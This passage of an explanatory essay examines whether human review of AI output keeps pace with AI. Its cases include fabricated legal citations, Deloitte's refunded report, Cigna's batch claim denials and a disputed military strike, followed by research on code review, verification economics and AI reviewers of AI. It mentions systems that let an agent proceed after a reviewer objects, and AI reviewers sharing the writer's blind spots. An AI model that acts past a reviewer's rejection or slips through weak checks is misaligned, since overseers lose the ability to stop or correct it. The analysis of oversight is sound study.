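American federal courts have had a sign-off rule for decades. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its claims rest on a reasonable inquiry, and the court can penalise a lawyer who didn't make one. The rule seems especially well suited to citations, because checking whether a cited case exists is structured work that takes a minute or two in a legal database.

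In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading the cases it cited, six of which didn't exist. The airline's lawyers couldn't find them and told the court. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

The case quickly became famous, but similar filings continued. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. By November 2025 it had more than 500 entries from around the world and was growing by two or three a day. Many involve people without a lawyer, who had no professional reviewer, but a large share involve filings that a lawyer had signed.

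In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations, after observing that fines and embarrassment evidently weren't deterring anyone. That counts against the premise that a penalty makes signers careful, although it may deter many lawyers who never appear in the database. But the penalty depends on someone noticing the invented citations, and a lawyer who has filed ten unchecked briefs without trouble may reasonably, if wrongly, feel safe.

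The signature did give the courts someone to punish. Other people who had a reason to look for the errors, often opposing lawyers, found them.

### Deloitte's refund

Much the same happened in Australia, where the employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The report also contained other invented references and an invented quotation from a judgment in the Robodebt litigation.

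The corrected version, published in October, disclosed that Deloitte had used a version of GPT-4o and listed 127 sources instead of 141. Deloitte refunded the last instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

Even if the recommendations didn't depend on the references, that is not very reassuring, because readers then can't use the references to judge them. The report had passed through a firm that sells assurance and a department that paid for it, and neither seems to have looked up the sources. Rudge did better because he knew the field. The sign-off rule depends on reviewers like him, but nobody had asked him to review the report.

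### Cigna's batch denials

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, published by ProPublica in March 2023, describes a system named PxDx at the US health insurer Cigna. PxDx checked whether the test or procedure on a claim was one that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, a Cigna doctor could sign the refusal as part of a batch without opening the patient's file, so a signature was not evidence that a doctor had reviewed the claim.

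Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way. They spent about 100 hours in total, an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, which is too short for a real check.

Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool and not AI, that it sped up payment for routine procedures, and that it denied nobody treatment because it applied only after patients had received their care. But a patient whose claim is refused after a test still gets the bill. ProPublica's figures don't show how many refusals were wrong, and perhaps most were correct under the policies. The record does establish that the review failed, because it was a formality that could not have caught any errors.

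Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, go ahead. Some of the health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and the judge did not accept Cigna's reading that this allowed an algorithm to decide. The ruling didn't settle whether any particular refusal was wrong.

### The strike on Minab

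The most serious case also has the least settled facts. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven, a Palantir targeting system that uses AI, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had released no findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part,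 if any, Claude had played in the strike.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. We can't infer from that average how long anyone spent on Minab, since many people work in parallel and planners may have prepared some targets well in advance. The pace is still a reason to ask how long the review took, and only the Pentagon can answer.

If the reports of old intelligence are right, a careful reviewer might still have approved the strike, because the proposed target would have matched the outdated file that produced it. Li and colleagues' argument about monitors that see only the record applies here, since the reviewer would have needed a recent look at the building. But if officers ignored warnings, they had the information and the failure was in how they used it. The public evidence can't yet distinguish between these explanations, which call for different remedies.

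### The cases side by side

| | Worked | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| A person approved each case | Swedish breast screening; Utah's renewals so far, on safety only | Court filings with invented cases; Deloitte's report; Cigna's denials, at least as a check; Minab, with the cause disputed; Michigan's fraud findings with staff involved |
| Nobody approved each case | Waymo on city streets; diabetic eye screening; machine-checked proofs | Robodebt; Michigan's automatic fraud findings; Air Canada's chatbot; Waymo on freeways |

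The Kenyan clinics don't fit because the AI there reviewed the clinicians. Waymo and Michigan each appear twice, so the number of cases in each box depends partly on what counts as one case.

The rule does not hold in every case. Waymo's city record and the eye-screening trials show that AI can work without a person reviewing each case. In *Mata v. Avianca*, errors got through even though a person had signed the work, which was structured and checkable.

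A defender of the rule could object that LoDuca and the Cigna doctors signed without reviewing anything, and that the rule requires both a review and a signature. That is a fair reading, but it makes the rule much harder to apply, because a manager who sees a signature can't easily tell whether a review took place. And if every failure after a signature is taken as proof that the review wasn't real, no failure could count as evidence against the rule.

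The table can't show how often either arrangement fails. Suppose 1,000 organisations use AI with a reviewer and 3% of them fail badly, while 100 use it without one and 15% fail. A journalist who found every failure would have 30 stories about reviewed systems and 15 about unreviewed ones. Review would look twice as dangerous, even though the unreviewed systems failed five times as often.

Real collections of cases are more skewed than that. Invented citations make easy stories, unlike correct ones. Some failures never surface, perhaps especially where nobody looks at individual cases. The successes are selected too. The eye-screening system is on the market because it passed the FDA's test, and Waymo still operates while its competitor Cruise does not. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner General Motors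 later abandoned robotaxis. A table drawn up in 2022 might have put both companies in the same category.

Charlotin's database has the same limit. It counts the invented citations that courts noticed, but not the filings that lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. Waymo's record is more useful mainly because it includes a denominator. To compare reviewed and unreviewed systems in general, researchers would have to list deployments before knowing how they turned out, and then follow all of them.

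## Whether human review can keep up with faster and better AI

Human review works only if people have time to look at what the AI produces. AI can produce more each year at a lower cost, while people read no faster. Organisations may therefore have to review a smaller share of the work, hire many more reviewers or find other ways to check it.

### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu turn this race into a formal model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). In the simplest version, every task has two costs:

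cost to automate = *i* ÷ *K*

cost to verify = *w* × *t* ÷ *S*

Here *i* is how hard the task is for AI, *K* is the available computing power and *w* is the wage. *t* is the time before anyone learns whether the result was right, from milliseconds for some programming errors to years for a start-up investment. *S* is the checker's experience.

Doubling computing power halves the cost of automating each task but doesn't change the cost of verifying it. The cost of verification falls only if checkers gain experience or accept lower pay, or if results become known sooner.

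A firm automates a task if AI costs less than the wage. It can afford to check the result if verification costs less than its checking budget. These two conditions divide work into four zones. The examples and shares below are only illustrations.

| Zone | AI is cheap enough | Checking is affordable | Example | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | A short program that anyone can run and test | 30% |
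| Runaway risk | Yes | No | A business strategy whose results take years to appear | 30% |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe | 20% |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Mentoring a troubled teenager | 20% |

The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. In this example it is 60% minus 50%, or 10 percentage points. This understates the problem, because 30% of tasks are in the runaway risk zone, where AI can do the work cheaply but people can't afford to check it, as with writing a strategy. The gap is smaller because it also subtracts the 20% of tasks, such as pipe repairs, that people can afford to check but AI can't do cheaply.

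Catalini, Hui and Wu acknowledge that the gap can be negative even when some automated work goes unverified. Yet in their equation for how far AI drifts from people's aims, a negative gap causes no drift. An organisation would do better to count its unverified work directly.

### Why a firm might skip the check

Suppose checking a case costs a firm $30 and prevents an average of $100 in harm. If the firm would bear only 20% of that harm, checking saves it $20, so it makes more money by not checking. Customers or the public bear the other $80. The firm would start checking only if it bore more than 30% of the harm.

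Competition can make this worse. If buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, they won't pay extra for it, and careful firms lose business to careless ones. Checking also produces tools and safety knowledge that rivals can use for free. Catalini, Hui and Wu therefore want stricter liability to give firms a reason to spend more on verification. Public agencies can face similar incentives. Under Robodebt, the government counted the savings while welfare recipients had to disprove the debts.

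### What the model assumes

Some of the model's results follow directly from its formulas. With unlimited computing power, AI can do every task cheaply, and the share of work that is both automated and verified can't exceed the share that people can afford to verify. But Catalini, Hui and Wu take the wage, the budget for verification and the growth of computing power as given, and they assume that automation reduces the time people spend practising.

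The paper's most important assumption is a large penalty on using AI to check other AI, because the two systems may share blind spots. The paper accepts that the cost of this checking would fall as computing improves. Without a large penalty, cheap AI checking could keep up with cheap AI work, so the pessimistic conclusion depends heavily on the size of that penalty, which nobody has measured across the economy.

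To test the model, researchers could follow the same types of task for several years. They would need to record the cost of producing the work, the hours spent checking it, the share released unchecked and the errors found later. They would also need to test how often AI checkers miss other AI systems' mistakes. Software companies already record much of this.

### Code that arrives faster than people can read it

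Programmers usually submit changes as "pull requests", which colleagues can review before the changes are merged into the main program. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

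The company approached its target in the tenth month. By then, it was labeling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated review covered more pull requests than human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

This looks like the loss of human oversight that the model predicts, but the rates at which the company reversed changes or fixed them after merging stayed flat. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught the mistakes, or the code was good enough that human comments had added little. Some defects may not have surfaced yet. Because the number of changes doubled, a flat rate still means about twice as many reversals. He and colleagues warn that the company was unusually well placed to benefit from AI, with no limits on how much its engineers could use.

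Other companies' data are less reassuring. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 figures from Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose by 91%, the average pull request grew by 154% and bug counts rose by 9%. Faros AI sells software for tracking engineering work, and teams that use AI heavily may differ from others in many ways.

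In public software projects, much AI-written code has no recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in popular projects. Its counts imply that about 39% had a recorded review and that people took part in reviewing only about 16%. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment, so the true share reviewed by people is probably higher. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests without a review was falling, though agents' changes still merged faster than people's in every month it covered.

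When people do review AI-written code, they seem to work harder at it. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* that reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code than on code written by people.

Agents' code doesn't seem to be clearly worse than people's. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that agents' pull requests in popular projects showed warning signs of security problems no more often than people's did, although agents differed greatly from one another. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared how often agents' and people's pull requests introduced bugs in each quarter, and found a significant difference in only one quarter. But people may give agents easier tasks, which would make the agents look better in both comparisons.

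These figures don't show how many defects reviewers missed, because the data include only defects that someone has found. A company could plant defects to see whether reviewers catch fewer of them as their workload grows.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human code review is already not worth the time it takes, since developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their hours on it while AI reviewers find a growing share of the defects. The flat reversal rate at He and colleagues' company gives this argument some support. But finding defects is only part of what human reviewers do. In Zhong and colleagues' data, more than 95% of AI reviewers' comments were about defects or improving the code, whereas people also asked how the code worked, discussed testing and passed on knowledge. A company that drops human review might see no extra bugs for a year and still end up with engineers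 who don't understand their own product.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

The best-known evidence that AI erodes professional skill is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. After endoscopists had begun using AI routinely, they found precancerous growths about a fifth less often when working without it. The small number of doctors and the differences between patients are reasons to doubt this result, and Margondai and colleagues list others. Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths. The number of growths found per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, although both would be expected to fall if the doctors had become less skilled. An earlier randomised trial had found that this type of AI did not improve detection, so it is unclear why doctors would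 have come to depend on it. Nobody appears to have replicated the study yet.

Research is mixed on whether older tools eroded their users' skills. Two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' skills. In aviation, automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. The aviation result is more worrying for AI review, because reviewers need those same abilities.

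Catalini, Hui and Wu give a formula for Bainbridge's other worry, that later generations will never acquire the skill because automation has taken over the routine work they would have learned from. They call this the "missing junior loop". In the model, a worker's experience eventually settles at

*S* = (hours of routine work + hours of simulated practice) ÷ *d*

where *d* is the share of experience that fades each year. If a junior examiner does 1,000 hours of routine work a year and a tenth of her experience fades, she ends up with the equivalent of 10,000 hours. If software takes over 80% of that work, she ends up with 2,000, and checking becomes five times as expensive. She would need 800 hours of simulated practice a year to make up for it.

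This probably exaggerates the loss, because the equation leaves out what people learn by reviewing. An examiner who compares AI drafts with medical records, and later learns which decisions were overturned on appeal, would surely learn something. Catalini, Hui and Wu cite research showing falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. That fits their theory, but it doesn't show that the next generation of reviewers will be worse. To find out, someone would have to give the same planted errors to juniors who learned mainly by reviewing AI and to juniors who learned by doing the work.

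### What human judgment still adds

The fact-checking projection suggested that even skilled reviewers may add less as AI improves. The strongest recent evidence that human judgment is still better comes from tasks with no quick test of who is right. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. The test set was the 92 pairs in which the researchers, after discussing their disagreements, strongly preferred one proposal. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

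Several limitations weaken this result. Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, and Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs that answered different research questions. More importantly, the only standard was other researchers' preferences, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would have lost marks whenever it disagreed with them. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also objected that neither the people, who had about ten minutes per proposal, nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

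AI did much better when researchers judged it by results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight AI research problems. Participants designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The tasks were deliberately easy to verify and gave quick feedback.

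People may have kept their advantage mainly on questions where the right answer can't be measured soon. *IdeaTaste* (2026) fits this pattern. In blinded expert review, AI-written research proposals scored below papers that people had published in 2026, with the largest gap in expected chances of success. But the lack of a quick measure also makes it hard to confirm that the experts' judgment is better.

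Another possible human advantage is consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions came in groups of four similar ones. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, the average fell to 86%.

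That doesn't show that people are more consistent, because nobody tested them for consistency. They averaged 90.8% on a single try, even after the researchers had removed the questions that people found hardest. The researchers had also picked questions that at least one model had got wrong.

People and models had trouble with different things. Across a larger set of candidate questions, people did best on visual ones and worst on mathematics and reasoning, while the models' order was nearly the reverse. A person can therefore be a valuable check on AI even without being more accurate overall. For example, an examiner might add more by checking the software's reading of a handwritten medical form against the original than by redoing the software's arithmetic.

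### Automatic checks

If people can't review everything, the safest replacement is a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A program can compare every payment with the payroll record or run thousands of tests on new code. Anthropic makes a similar argument for automating some AI safety research, which it considers comparatively safe when fixes are tested against an objective benchmark instead of being judged by a fallible person.

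An automatic check can test only what somebody thought to specify. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) used planted errors, and in one of them a program calculated part-year insurance premiums by always dividing by 365 days, although the convention in that business was to use the actual number of days. Nothing in the code reveals the mistake. If someone writes the convention down, a test can catch the mistake every time, so much of the human work moves from reading outputs to writing requirements.

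### AI that reviews AI

AI reviewers can handle checks that are harder to specify. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test in which 65 defects planted in scientific software went through automatic checks and then an AI reviewer. The reviewer rejected 46 of them, 44 for the right reason. When the researchers switched off one automatic check, the reviewer caught every defect that check would have stopped. Models that caught more defects also tended to reject more sound changes, so an organisation has to choose between the two errors, as it does with human reviewers.

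*The End of Code Review* describes AI reviews as "deterministic", meaning that the same code always gets the same verdict. But in the astrophysics test, GPT models' verdicts on the same defect-free package varied from one review to the next. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites a study of 3,109 pull requests that found substantial noise in AI reviewers' feedback.

An AI reviewer may share the errors of the AI it reviews. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) asks what independent evidence remains if one model writes a change and another approves it. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty. A reviewer that misses 10% of the faulty changes lets five through. If it shares the writer's blind spots and misses 60%, it lets 30 through, although the approval records may look just as good.

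There is some evidence that different AI models make the same errors. In Kelly and colleagues' test, 15 of 18 models from three companies failed the same version of one spatial puzzle, although they mostly solved the three similar versions. *The Specification as Quality Gate* found that AI reviewers caught all the textbook programming mistakes they were tested on. For mistakes that depended on a particular business's conventions, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending partly on which family of models did the reviewing. A reviewer from another company can therefore help, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors.

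Sharing errors with the AI writer doesn't necessarily make an AI reviewer worse than a human one, because people miss things too. If there are 50 faults, a person who catches 60% of them would let 20 through. An AI reviewer that catches 70% would let through only 15, even if it shared all 15 mistakes with the writer. An organisation has to measure both reviewers on errors that its AI actually makes.

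### Sampling, permissions and insurance

Sampling lets a small team monitor a large system. If 4% of outputs are wrong, a random sample of 500 will usually estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points. A million outputs require a sample barely larger than 10,000 outputs do, so sampling can keep up with AI when case-by-case review can't. But sampling only estimates how many errors there are. If 4% of a million outputs are wrong, reviewers who check 500 will correct about 20 of the 40,000 errors.

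Limiting what an AI is allowed to do reduces the harm from errors that nobody catches. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, proposes widening an agent's authority one type of action at a time, with a permanent minimum of human approval. An agent's good record of editing test files would not count towards permission to change a live database. This approach would also reduce the repeated approvals that Brandwine expects people to give carelessly. Jarmak adds that a reviewer's rejection must be able to stop the action. Some systems record the objection and let the agent go ahead anyway.

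Insurance could give firms a reason to keep using these checks. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect AI companies to sell insured results, not just software. Insurers could charge firms less if they sample their outputs and keep good records, as they do for buildings with sprinklers. However, insurance works best when losses are independent. If thousands of firms use the same model, one flaw could lead to claims from all of them at once.

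Insurance also pays only after the harm is done. If software wrongly stopped the warehouse worker's benefit, she would still need a person who could restore it quickly, even if the agency were well insured.
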